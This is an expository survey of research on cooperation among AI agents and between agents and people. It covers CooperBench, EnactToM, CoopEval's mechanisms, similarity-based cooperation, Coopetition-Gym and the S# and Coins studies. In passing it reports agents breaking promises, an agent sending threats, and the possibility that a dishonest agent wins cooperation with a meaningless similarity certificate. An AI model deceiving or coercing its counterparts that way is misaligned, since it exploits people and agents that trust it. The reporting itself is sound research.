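A poor score in a mixed-motive test could mean that an agent put its own interests first, or that it was bad at working with anyone. CooperBench helps separate these explanations because its agents have few conflicting interests.

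*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks drawn from 12 open-source libraries. The two agents in each pair had to add different features to the same program. Experienced programmers had checked that both features could work together, but adding them often meant changing the same lines of code. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. When they finished, the researchers merged their work and ran the tests for both features. A small model fixed trivial clashes, such as different indentation, so they would not count as failures.

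Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded in only about 25 per cent of the tasks, roughly half the success rate of a single agent adding both features. Each agent's partner was a copy of the same model, so unfamiliarity was hardly the problem. The gap was largest for tasks of medium difficulty.

Letting the agents talk reduced the number of conflicts between their edits but didn't raise their success rate. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) explains that agents confused where to change the code with what the change should be. Two agents can agree to edit different lines and still write features that don't work together.

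The agents also sent vague or late messages, left questions unanswered and broke promises. In one exchange, an agent warned that a planned edit would cause a conflict. Its partner said it would make the edit anyway, and included the first agent's code in it. The partner had nothing to gain from a conflict, whereas a person who did this in a salary negotiation might be called selfish.

Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that the main obstacle is social intelligence, not coding skill. The comparison with solo agents supports this, because the same models could often write the code when working alone. But the setting probably made teamwork unusually difficult, because the agents couldn't see each other's work before the final merge and the software that ran them wasn't designed for teams. Khatua and colleagues didn't compare different ways of organising the agents. Two human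 programmers under the same restrictions might also do worse than one, and newer models might do better than these two from 2025.

### Do private goals make it worse?

*EnactToM* comes closer to testing the effect of conflicting motives, because it has 150 cooperative tasks and 150 mixed ones, in which agents also have private goals. Agents in a simulated house have to move objects, open cupboards and so on. They can't all enter the same rooms, they know different facts, and they can send only a few messages. To make sure a task is physically possible, *EnactToM* first runs it with every secret revealed, and discards it if the agents still fail.

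The designers made two sets of tasks. For the harder set, they gave the task-writing program more examples of tasks that GPT-5.4 and two other models had failed. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the agents completed the task.

| Model | Standard, cooperative | Standard, mixed | Hard, cooperative | Hard, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini-Pro** | 53.0 | 22.2 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| **Gemini-Flash** | 43.9 | 40.7 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
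| **GPT-5.4** | 21.2 | 13.0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| **o3** | 13.6 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| **Kimi-K2.5** | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 10.6 | 11.1 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| **DeepSeek-v3.2** | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.6 | 9.3 |
| **Average** | 21.6 | 15.1 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

In the standard set, six of the seven models did worse on mixed tasks than on cooperative ones. In the hard set, four of the seven did better on mixed tasks, and the average scores for the two types are almost the same. So private goals don't reliably make tasks harder, but the evidence for this is weak. The percentages are consistent with 22 cooperative and 18 mixed tasks in each set, with three attempts at each task. If so, Kimi-K2.5's higher score on hard mixed tasks comes from 5 successes in 54 attempts, against 2 in 66 on hard cooperative tasks. Some of Kimi-K2.5's runs were also missing and counted as failures. Gemini-Pro did much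 worse on mixed tasks, and its difference is the only one in the table that is large compared with its margin of error.

The cooperative and mixed tasks also differ in more than motives, since each task is a separate puzzle in its own house. Many of the private goals create little conflict. The paper says they don't directly oppose the shared goal, although in one of its examples the team needs a fridge open while one agent privately wants it closed. That agent could pass only by giving up its private goal, so a pass shows that the team achieved the shared goal but doesn't show that the agents found a good compromise.

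EnactToM gives stronger evidence about teamwork. After each hard task, EnactToM asked agents what their partners knew. The agents answered 45 per cent of these questions correctly on average, yet no model completed any hard task in all three attempts. In one cooperative task, where no agent had a reason to withhold information, only one agent knew which cabinet a picture frame belonged in. It spent 15 turns on other jobs before mentioning this, and by then a partner had put the frame on the wrong cabinet.

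### What a high score supports

A high score in the Concordia contest shows only that the agent, running on a particular language model, did better than its rivals in a few known kinds of scenario with a few known kinds of character. That isn't enough to call the agent generally cooperative, because the leader in the first round lost its place as soon as it met the other finalists. A high score in the 2023 Melting Pot contest doesn't even show that an agent was good for its partners.

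A low score in a mixed-motive test doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is selfish, because agents in CooperBench and EnactToM often failed even when their interests agreed.

To establish construct validity, researchers need to show that these tests measure cooperation and not something correlated with it. They could run the same task in three versions: alone, with a partner who has the same goal, and with a partner whose goals partly conflict. Suppose agent A completes 80 per cent of tasks alone, 50 per cent with a shared goal and 45 per cent with partly conflicting goals, while agent B completes 60, 58 and 45 per cent. They tie on the third version, but A loses 30 points to poor teamwork and 5 to the conflict, while B loses 2 and 13. A's developers should work on communication, and B's should look at how it bargains. CooperBench already has the first two versions, and EnactToM has tasks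 of the second and third kinds, though not as versions of the same task.

Researchers should also check whether the benchmarks give consistent results. If they all measure a general ability to cooperate, a model that does well on one should tend to do better on the others than its general competence would predict. The published results can't show whether this is true, because they cover such different models. DeepSeek-V3.2 is the only model that clearly appears in two of the three newer benchmarks, and CooperBench shares no model with either M3-Bench or EnactToM. Running the same models on all three would be a fairly cheap way to find out, and would require no new benchmark.

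## Comparing cooperation mechanisms under fixed conditions

The contests and benchmarks discussed so far mostly kept the rules fixed and compared agents. In an online marketplace, by contrast, other companies often supply the agents, and each agent serves its own user, but the marketplace's owner can change the rules of trade. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde calls for research that compares such rules while keeping the agents and the games the same.

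Developers could instead make their agents generous, but as noted earlier, they have financial reasons not to. A good cooperation mechanism works even if every agent cares only about its own payoff.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires a cooperation mechanism to leave agents free to act as they could in the original game and to add no extra points. If a mechanism could add points, the marketplace owner could solve any dilemma by using them to reward good behaviour.

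### Four ways to change the rules

**Repetition** means the same agents play the game repeatedly. After each round they see what everyone did, and there is some chance of another round. A supplier that will probably deal with the same buyer next month has a reason to deliver good parts this month. In the fishing game, each family gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The earlier calculation about future earnings applies here, so a 50 per cent chance of another season is enough to sustain cooperation with a neighbour that never forgives a defection.

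Under **reputation**, each agent gets a new partner every round, along with a record of what that partner did before. Buyers in online marketplaces use this kind of record when they read a seller's reviews. Judging the record is difficult. If it shows that a seller's agent defected last round, the agent may have cheated an honest partner, or it may have been punishing a partner that had cheated.

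One rule for judging defections is that agents lose their good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. To apply it, an agent needs to know about its partner's past partners, and about their partners too. CoopEval therefore has two versions of reputation. Reputation− shows only the partner's own recent games, while Reputation+ also traces the records of earlier partners.

**Mediation** adds a third party that publishes its plan. Each agent then chooses whether to act for itself or delegate to the mediator. In the fishing game, the mediator could promise to cooperate for both families if both delegate, and to defect for a family that delegates alone. If the neighbour delegates, a family gets 3 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting for itself. If the neighbour doesn't delegate, the mediator defects for the family, as a selfish family would do anyway. Delegating is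 therefore never worse than acting for itself, and sometimes better.

**Contracting** lets agents agree on payments that depend on what they do. Suppose the two families sign a contract under which a lone defector pays the cooperator 3. The table shows each family's earnings after the payment, listing the first family's earnings first.

| | Second family cooperates | Second family defects |
|---|---|---|
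| **First family cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **First family defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The first family now earns 3 by cooperating, whatever the second does. If it defects, it earns 2 when the second cooperates and 1 when the second defects. Cooperating is always better, so both families cooperate and nobody has to pay. Any payment above 2 would have the same effect. But someone has to be able to see who defected and collect the payment, and some losses are hard to compensate with money.

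### What CoopEval found

Tewolde and colleagues presented CoopEval at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They tested six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** Mutual cooperation earns 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and the cooperator nothing.
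- **Public goods game:** Each of three players can keep 1 point or put it in a fund, which grows by half before the players divide it equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2 and the other earns the lower price minus 2.
- **Trust game:** An investor decides whether to put more money into a partner's business, and the partner decides whether to share the returns.

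Each model had instructions to maximise its own points. The instructions didn't name the games and labelled the actions with neutral codes, which made it harder for a model to repeat a well-known answer. For mediation and contracting, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, then all the agents voted on the proposals, but they could still refuse to use the winning one. For repetition and reputation, each round had an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and agents saw the last three rounds. The researchers ran every combination three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

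To compare games with different payoffs, they rescaled the results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows their averages. The other columns show the payoffs they report for each game, rescaled here in the same way.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
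| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Reputation+** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Reputation−** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| **Contracting** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

With no mechanism, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time, whether or not it used step-by-step reasoning. Under the mechanisms, the reasons the models wrote for their choices were mostly about their own payoffs. This suggests that many models cooperated because the mechanisms made it worthwhile, as intended.

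The averages don't show how the agents divided the gains. In the public goods game, everyone earns 1 if all defect and 1.5 if all cooperate. Under contracting, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if all had defected. The margins of error are wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A marketplace owner would want to know about such an unequal division even if the average were perfect.

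### Similar guarantees, unequal results

The four mechanisms look much more alike in theory. Tewolde and colleagues consider games in which all players choose once, at the same time. They prove that if some combination of actions gives every player strictly more than an equilibrium of the game does, then adding mediation or contracting produces a game that has a subgame perfect equilibrium with those higher payoffs. The same holds for repetition and Reputation+ if the chance of another round is high enough.

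In a subgame perfect equilibrium, each player's strategy is still a best reply at every later point in the game, even after someone has broken the plan. This rules out threats that a player wouldn't want to carry out. In the proof for each mechanism, the players follow the better plan and return to the original equilibrium if anyone deviates.

The guarantee is weaker for Reputation−, and for any version of repetition or reputation that shows only recent rounds. For these, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that an ordinary equilibrium exists if the history shown is long enough. That equilibrium may depend on threats that aren't credible. Their experiments showed only three rounds, so the weaker guarantee is the relevant one for repetition and both kinds of reputation.

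More importantly, the theorem proves that a good equilibrium exists, but not that agents will find it, and everyone defecting for ever is also an equilibrium. Contracting probably did well because a good contract leaves agents with little to work out. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting whatever the others did. An agent under such a contract doesn't have to predict anybody's behaviour, and a group needs only one good proposal.

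Mediation also makes the last decision simple, but GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one option was best but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

Under the reputation mechanism, every agent must interpret a history in every round. A language model classified the agents' reasoning as showing uncertainty about other players' intentions or strategies in 58 per cent of cases under this mechanism. Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

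Tewolde suggests that the mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and use that to make a good decision. This fits the results, but the experiments didn't test it directly. Researchers could test it by replacing the raw histories with a simple label, such as "in good standing", and leaving everything else the same. If legibility is the problem, cooperation should rise.

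People may respond differently from the models, which did much better with repeated partners. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. However, the people in that experiment had received help and could then help somebody else, which isn't quite the same as rewarding a good reputation.

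### When successful agents spread

A marketplace won't always have equal numbers of each model, because users will tend to drop agents that earn little and copy those that earn a lot. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a method from evolutionary game theory. They started with equal shares of the six models, and at each of 1,000 steps, models that earned more against the current mix increased their share. The final score is the average for the resulting population.

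| Mechanism | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracting** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

There are no figures for reputation because the method requires a payoff for each combination of models, and partners kept changing in the reputation games.

In the fishing game, selection can favour either defection or cooperation. If families play for a single season, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so cooperators die out. Suppose instead that they play for ten seasons, and some families play tit-for-tat while the rest always defect. When two tit-for-tat families meet, they earn 30 each, and when two defectors meet, they earn 10 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector earns 14. If *p* is the share of families playing tit-for-tat, tit-for-tat families earn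 9 + 21*p* on average and defectors earn 10 + 4*p*. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads if *p* is more than 1/17, or about 6 per cent, and dies out if it is less.

The starting mix can therefore decide the result, and CoopEval's simulation started with equal shares. Each model's behaviour stayed fixed as its share changed, and the simulation didn't introduce an agent built to exploit the others. The figures are good evidence that selection among these six models favours cooperation under the three mechanisms, but much weaker evidence that cooperation would survive in a market where developers keep releasing new agents.

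### Cooperating with agents like oneself

Researchers can also add new mechanisms to CoopEval's software. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) studies one that gives agents a score for how similar they are to their partners. Two copies of the same program will probably make the same choice, so an agent that cooperates can expect its copy to cooperate too.

Whether this is a good reason to cooperate is controversial. Evidential decision theory treats an agent's choice as evidence about what its copy will do, which favours cooperating. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice causes, and cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate, so the theory recommends defecting.

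Kundu and colleagues propose a simple model of the evidential reasoning, in which *b* is the probability that the partner will switch if the agent switches. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 each, and an agent that switches to defecting expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b*. Two defectors earn 1 each, and an agent that switches to cooperating expects 2*b*. If *b* is more than 1/2, switching lowers the agent's expected payoff in the first case and raises it in the second, and mutual cooperation is the only stable outcome for agents that reason in this way.

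The researchers told nine language models how similar they were to their partner, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent, and recorded ten decisions at each level. Six models always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at 80 but not at all at the highest levels. GPT-4o chose roughly at random at every level.

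The source of the score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. In another experiment, five of the models were told that the score came either from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas, or from comparing random coin tosses. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored the random scores, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 per cent of the time, respectively, when a random score was 100. A dishonest agent might therefore win cooperation with a meaningless certificate of similarity.

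Kundu and colleagues also calculated real scores from the models' answers to four sets of questions, then had the models play each other. When the scores came from moral or personality questions, payoffs averaged about 1.72, which recovers 72 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. They rank this as the second most effective mechanism so far, just above mediation. But the ranking compares a result from the prisoner's dilemma with CoopEval's averages over four games. In two of those games, the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, most mechanisms did worse than in the prisoner's dilemma.

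In the prisoner's dilemma alone, CoopEval's average payoffs were 1.77 for repetition, 1.83 for mediation and 1.84 for contracting. Against these payoffs, the same similarity scores would rank fourth, still well above reputation. When the models judged their own similarity to their partners, the best version reached 1.80 and would rank third instead of level with contracting. The two studies used different models, so none of these small differences means much.

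### Changing the rewards instead

*Coopetition-Gym v1* keeps the rules of each game the same and changes what the agents try to maximise, which is the opposite of CoopEval's approach. Coopetition is a business term for relationships in which firms cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it. The package has 20 environments for reinforcement learning, covering interdependence, trust, teamwork and reciprocity. Its developers trained 16 algorithms in these environments with several rewards.

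Each environment has an interdependence matrix, a table of numbers between 0 and 1. The entry *Dᵢⱼ* is the weight that agent *i* puts on agent *j*'s payoff. It works like the weight *w* described earlier, except that it describes how much *i* depends on *j* rather than how kind *i* is, and *Dᵢⱼ* can differ from *Dⱼᵢ*. In one environment, which models a joint venture between Samsung and Sony to make LCD screens, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff because it relied heavily on Samsung's factories, while Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's.

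The developers compare three kinds of reward. With a private reward, an agent learns from its own payoff. With an integrated reward, it also counts its partners' payoffs, weighted by the matrix. With a cooperative reward, every agent receives the average payoff of the group.

Applying these rewards to the fishing game shows how the choice can change a ranking. Suppose one algorithm learns to cooperate, another learns to defect, and each meets a partner that always cooperates.

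| Reward | Cooperating algorithm | Defecting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Private** | 3 | 5 |
| **Integrated, with Samsung's weight of 0.64** | 4.92 | 5 |
| **Integrated, with Sony's weight of 0.86** | 5.58 | 5 |
| **Cooperative** | 3 | 2.5 |

The defecting algorithm ranks first in the top two rows and the cooperating one in the bottom two, although neither has changed its behaviour. Rewards also affect what algorithms learn. With private rewards, two selfish learners should both learn to defect in this game, but with cooperative rewards each does best to cooperate. A ranking based on one reward could therefore reflect the researchers' choice of reward more than the quality of the algorithms.

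*Coopetition-Gym v1* therefore produces three rankings for each environment. Varying the reward also showed that training with the MASAC algorithm became unstable in some of the teamwork environments, a fault that testing with a single reward would not have revealed.

Rankings also change with the type of environment. Some algorithms learn from each agent's own observations, while others use information from all the agents during training. The algorithms that used shared information did better in environments about interdependence and teamwork, but the independent learners did as well or better in environments about trust and reciprocity.

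### How far to trust a ranking

CoopEval's ranking depends on the choice of games. Contracting beats mediation by 0.11 on average, but nearly all of that lead comes from the public goods game. Without that game, contracting would average 0.78 and mediation 0.77. In the trust game, repetition did better than either.

The order is almost reversed in the Stag Hunt, where fear, rather than greed, keeps players from cooperating. Tewolde and colleagues tested this game as a check and left it out of the averages. Average payoffs were 4.96 for Reputation−, 4.89 for Reputation+, 4.79 for repetition, 4.71 for mediation, 4.33 for contracting and 3.67 for no mechanism. Contracting may have done worst of the five mechanisms because it is more complicated than the problem requires.

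Changing the settings affects some comparisons more than others. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers tried five combinations of history length and chance of another round. Repetition earned an average of at least 1.77 in all five, and neither kind of reputation ever earned more than 1.54. That gap seems reliable for these models. But Reputation+ beat Reputation− in two of the five combinations, so the claim that extra information does harm is much less secure, at least in this game.

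Tewolde also warns that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so its results compare those versions rather than whole families of mechanism. The voting procedure may have helped mediation and contracting, while the reputation systems gave agents no way to agree on how to judge a record. A reputation system with a clear shared norm might do much better.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* shows how much luck can affect a ranking. Its developers first trained each algorithm with seven random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. When they later ran more seeds, the average results of four algorithms in one environment fell by 59 to 93 per cent. For two of the four, a statistical test indicated that the runs fell into two groups, one with high scores and one with low. If a run were equally likely to land in either group, at least five of the first seven would land in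 the high group about 23 per cent of the time.

One safeguard is to compare algorithms with a calculated standard as well as with each other. The package has seven reference solutions, strategies derived from the mathematics of the games. In teamwork environments, for example, one reference represents agents that free-ride and another the best result for the group. An algorithm that scores between them has achieved some, but not all, of the possible cooperation.

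However, the references can be wrong too. In the package's model of a four-person team, each member receives a quarter of 25 × *S*^0.7, where *S* is the team's total effort, and loses 1 for each unit of their own effort. Members who ignore their teammates' payoffs stop adding effort when another unit would bring them no more than 1, which happens when *S* is about 137, or 34 each. *Coopetition-Gym v1* gives the free-riding level as 3.53 each, but at that level another unit would bring a selfish member almost 2, so they would keep adding effort. If the software used 3.53 as its reference, selfish agents would look cooperative because they would contribute about ten times the stated free-riding level.

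Despite these problems, CoopEval gives good evidence that rules can move these models from almost complete defection to frequent cooperation, and that repetition worked better than reputation in all four dilemmas. But it gives little reason to prefer contracting to mediation in a new setting. The marketplace owner would learn more from the result for the game most like the marketplace than from the overall average.

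### Mechanism cards

Tewolde proposes that researchers publish a "mechanism card" for each mechanism, much as AI companies publish model cards describing a model's purpose, testing and limitations. A card would list what the mechanism needs, its formal guarantees, the version tested, and its results and safety failures. A card for contracting, filled in with CoopEval's results, might look like this.

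| Entry | Contracting, as tested in CoopEval |
|---|---|
| **Requirements** | Agents can transfer something of value; somebody can observe their actions and enforce payment |
| **Guarantee** | Any outcome that is better for everyone than an existing equilibrium can become a subgame perfect equilibrium; everyone rejecting the contract and defecting can remain one |
| **Version tested** | Each agent proposes a contract, a vote selects one, and the agents can still reject it |
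| **Agents and games** | Six language models in four social dilemmas and the Stag Hunt |
| **Results** | 0.801 on average, from 0.71 in the traveller's dilemma to 0.88 in the public goods game; lowest of the mechanisms in the Stag Hunt |
| **Observed failures** | One model averaged less than it would have earned under mutual defection; two weaker models struggled with contracts in the Stag Hunt |
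| **Not tested** | Harm to outsiders, agents built to exploit others, disputes about who broke the contract |

A mechanism's requirements may matter more to a designer than its score. A marketplace that holds deposits from its sellers can enforce a contract, but two agents that meet through an open messaging protocol may have nobody to collect the payment. A reputation system that works moderately well could be more useful to them than a contract that neither can enforce. Tewolde similarly argues that there may be no universally best mechanism, because different designers control different parts of an interaction.

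A card would also need a date and a list of the models tested. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B lowered the averages for mediation and contracting, so the same rules could score higher with newer models. The scores could also fall if newer models are better at writing contracts that favour themselves.

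## Building and testing agents for mixed-motive play with people

CoopEval's language models played only with each other, so a marketplace owner can't learn from its results how customers would treat the same agents. That requires building an agent for people and testing it with them. The developers choose a task and its payoffs, decide who will stand in for the human partner in training, and give the agent an objective. They then train or prompt the agent and let people play with it. Each of these choices affects what the final scores mean.

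### Choosing a task and its payoffs

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has only two options, so it is hard to tell a selfish agent from an incompetent one. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) uses a richer task called Coins. Two players of different colours walk around a small room where coins of both colours appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points.

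Suppose two coins of each colour appear. If both players take only their own colour, each earns 2. If each takes one coin of each colour, each earns 2, loses 2 and ends with nothing. Taking a nearby coin always adds a point, so Coins is a social dilemma. Players also have to reach the coins efficiently, which lets people judge an agent's motives and its skill separately.

For their later studies, McKee and colleagues added 2 points to every payoff, because people react more strongly to losses than to equal gains. Collecting a coin of their own colour now gave a player 3 points and their partner 2, while collecting a coin of the partner's colour gave the player 3 and the partner 0. Taking the partner's coins was still tempting and wasteful. But the change also meant that a considerate agent that collected many of its own coins earned points for its partner too.

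### Standing in for the human partner

Training an agent can take thousands or millions of interactions, far more than human volunteers will complete, so the agent usually trains with simulated partners instead. The simplest follow a fixed strategy, such as always cooperating or playing tit-for-tat. They are easy to run, and researchers can pair every agent with exactly the same ones, but real people may not behave like any of them.

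Developers can instead train the substitute on records of human behaviour. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) built agents for a negotiation in which two players divide books, hats and balls. The players value the items differently and can score up to 10 points each, but both score 0 if they fail to agree. The researchers trained a program to imitate human negotiators, using 5,808 written negotiations between people.

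Nearly 80 per cent of those negotiations had ended in a deal, so the imitation tended to agree however bad the terms were. In one practice negotiation, it gave up a hat worth 7 points to it and accepted a deal that gave it nothing and its opponent 8 points. An agent that trains with such a partner has little reason to learn to compromise.

An agent can also infer what its partner wants from the partner's actions. Suppose an agent playing Coins starts by assuming that a person is equally likely to be selfish or considerate. It expects a selfish player to take a nearby coin of the agent's colour 90 per cent of the time, and a considerate one to take it 10 per cent of the time. If the person walks past two such coins, the odds are 81 to 1 that they are considerate.

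But the person may still be getting used to the controls. If a clumsy selfish player takes only 60 per cent of these coins, and a clumsy considerate one takes 30 per cent by accident, seeing the person walk past two coins gives odds of only about 3 to 1 that they are considerate. An agent that doesn't allow for clumsiness will often mistake a clumsy selfish player for a considerate one.

Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, used simple rules of this kind in a game where a person and an AI agent catch moving targets for a shared score. One rule kept the agent from interfering when the person was already pursuing a target, and another sent it after targets the person was unlikely to choose. Because the score was shared, the agents had to predict where a person would go but not whether the person would cheat.

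The quickest substitute for a human participant is a language model prompted to play one, but it may be a poor substitute. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time in a setting where people averaged 28.5 per cent.

### Choosing what the agent pursues

Chawla and colleagues gave some agents a selfish objective and others a fair one. They adapted a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which an agent values a deal at

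own points − *a* × partner's lead − *b* × own lead.

A player who is not ahead has a lead of 0. For the selfish agents, *a* and *b* were both 0. For the fair agents, both were 0.75, so a 5–5 split was worth 5 and an 8–2 split in the agent's favour was worth only 3.5.

This kind of fairness can conflict with joint benefit. In one of the study's negotiations, a selfish agent got 7 points and the person got 10. A fair agent would have valued that deal at 4.75, less than a 5–5 split, even though the unequal deal gives both sides more points. An agent that put a positive weight on its partner's points, as described earlier, would have preferred the unequal deal.

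McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, the angle described earlier, as a target for how each agent should divide rewards. Some agents were selfish, and others were prosocial, with a target of equal rewards. Each agent trained with copies of itself for 50 million steps. The selfish agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone, so their joint score stayed around zero. The prosocial ones learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but their joint score rose well above zero.

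Developers can give a language model its objective in a prompt. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) used three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner, and the selfish one to maximise its own payoff. The fair one balanced its own interest and the collective interest, giving slightly more weight to its own. Prompting takes much less time than training, but the same prompt may produce different behaviour in another model.

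### An algorithm that could talk

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) looked for an algorithm that could quickly learn to cooperate with people in games its designers hadn't anticipated. They began by comparing 25 existing algorithms, from versions of tit-for-tat to programs that learn as they play. The algorithms played each other in a wide range of two-player games, in matches of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Only S++ was among the best on all six measures of success.

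The researchers then paired S++ with people in four games, each lasting at least 50 rounds. Both players cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of the rounds. S++ had succeeded with 24 other algorithms but did not succeed with people, although pairs of people also failed to cooperate consistently.

People often use talk to establish cooperation, even when nothing forces them to keep their word. The researchers therefore extended S++ so that it could send and respond to messages, and called the result S# ("S sharp"). It works as follows:

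1. S# uses the payoffs to work out a set of strategies, such as bullying the partner or offering a fair deal and punishing anyone who breaks it.
2. It keeps the strategies that could earn at least its current target per round.
3. From these, it picks one that fits the partner's latest proposal, if there is one.
4. It follows that strategy for several rounds and sends messages that describe the plan.
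5. It moves its target towards what it actually earned, then chooses again.

In the fishing game from earlier sections, S# might start with a target of 4 per season and try to bully its neighbour. If the neighbour retaliates, S# earns less and its target falls. Once the target reaches 3, mutual cooperation is enough to meet it.

Crandall and colleagues ran three studies of S# with 220 people, who played 472 games in total. In the last study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and a third game with each other and with S#. Allowing messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

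Pairs of S# agents cooperated much more than pairs of people. The preprint *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) traces this to two human habits. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was going well, which almost always lowered their own payoff, and a sizeable share broke promises. S# rarely did either. The researchers estimated that people who had been as loyal and honest as S# would have cooperated nearly as often as pairs of S# agents. But S# sent more threats and other hostile messages than people did, and less praise.

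The software hid who the partner was, and many participants couldn't tell S# from a person. The study is therefore good evidence that people will cooperate with the way S# behaves, but it doesn't show that they would cooperate as much if they knew it was a machine. A follow-up, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, notes that S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it can't send messages, so the result also depends on communication.

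### Preferring warm agents and incompetent ones

For the Coins studies, McKee and colleagues built four agents by combining the selfish and prosocial objectives with two levels of skill. Steady agents made the moves they chose, while trembling agents had half of their moves overridden. Participants played one-minute rounds with real money at stake and rated each agent's warmth and competence. In the first two studies, they played with all four agents and said which they preferred. In the third, each person played with one agent and then chose whether to play another round with it or alone.

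The table shows, as odds ratios, how the ratings predicted people's preferences. A ratio above 1 means people preferred agents they rated higher on that quality, and a ratio below 1 means they preferred agents they rated lower.

| Study | People | Measure of preference | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 101 | Stated preference between two agents | 2.23 | 0.78 |
| **2** | 99 | The same, with no negative payoffs | 2.63 | 0.81 |
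| **3** | 301 | Choice to play with the agent again or alone | 2.10 | No significant effect |

The preference for warm agents appeared in all three studies. Participants' ratings of the agent also predicted their choices better than their scores did. In the third study, on a scale from 0 to 1, a model using the ratings fit the data at 0.24, compared with 0.10 for a model using the scores.

McKee and colleagues hadn't expected people to prefer less competent agents. One possible reason is that a clumsy selfish agent steals fewer coins than an efficient one, and people did prefer the trembling selfish agent to the steady one. But in the first two studies, perceived competence still mattered after the researchers accounted for people's scores, so lost points can't be the whole explanation. People may also enjoy doing better than their partner.

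The result was weaker in the third study, where people had to act on their preference and competence made no significant difference. That study also had people choose between an agent and no partner, rather than between two agents. Someone who would prefer a clumsy partner to a skilful one might still choose either over playing alone.

Participants' comments suggest that an agent's being easy to exploit can affect how its partner feels. Several participants felt guilty about taking points from the prosocial agents, while one said a selfish agent "felt like he was taunting me". A shop that chose its sales agent by customers' preferences might therefore get one that is pleasant and easy to exploit, which would be better for the customers than for the shop.

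### Counting the deals that fail

Chawla and colleagues trained six negotiators. Each had either a selfish or a fair objective and practised with one of three partners: the imitation of people described above, an agent already trained to be selfish, or one already trained to be fair. If a practice negotiation reached 20 messages without a deal, both sides got nothing. The researchers then collected about 100 negotiations between each of the six and people recruited online in the United States.

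The table shows the results. The last column gives the share of negotiations that ended without a deal.

| Objective and practice partner | Agent's points, deals only | Agent's points, all negotiations | Person's points, all negotiations | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Selfish, with imitation of people** | 6.96 | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| **Selfish, with fair agent** | 6.88 | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
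| **Selfish, with selfish agent** | 6.54 | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| **Fair, with fair agent** | 6.43 | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
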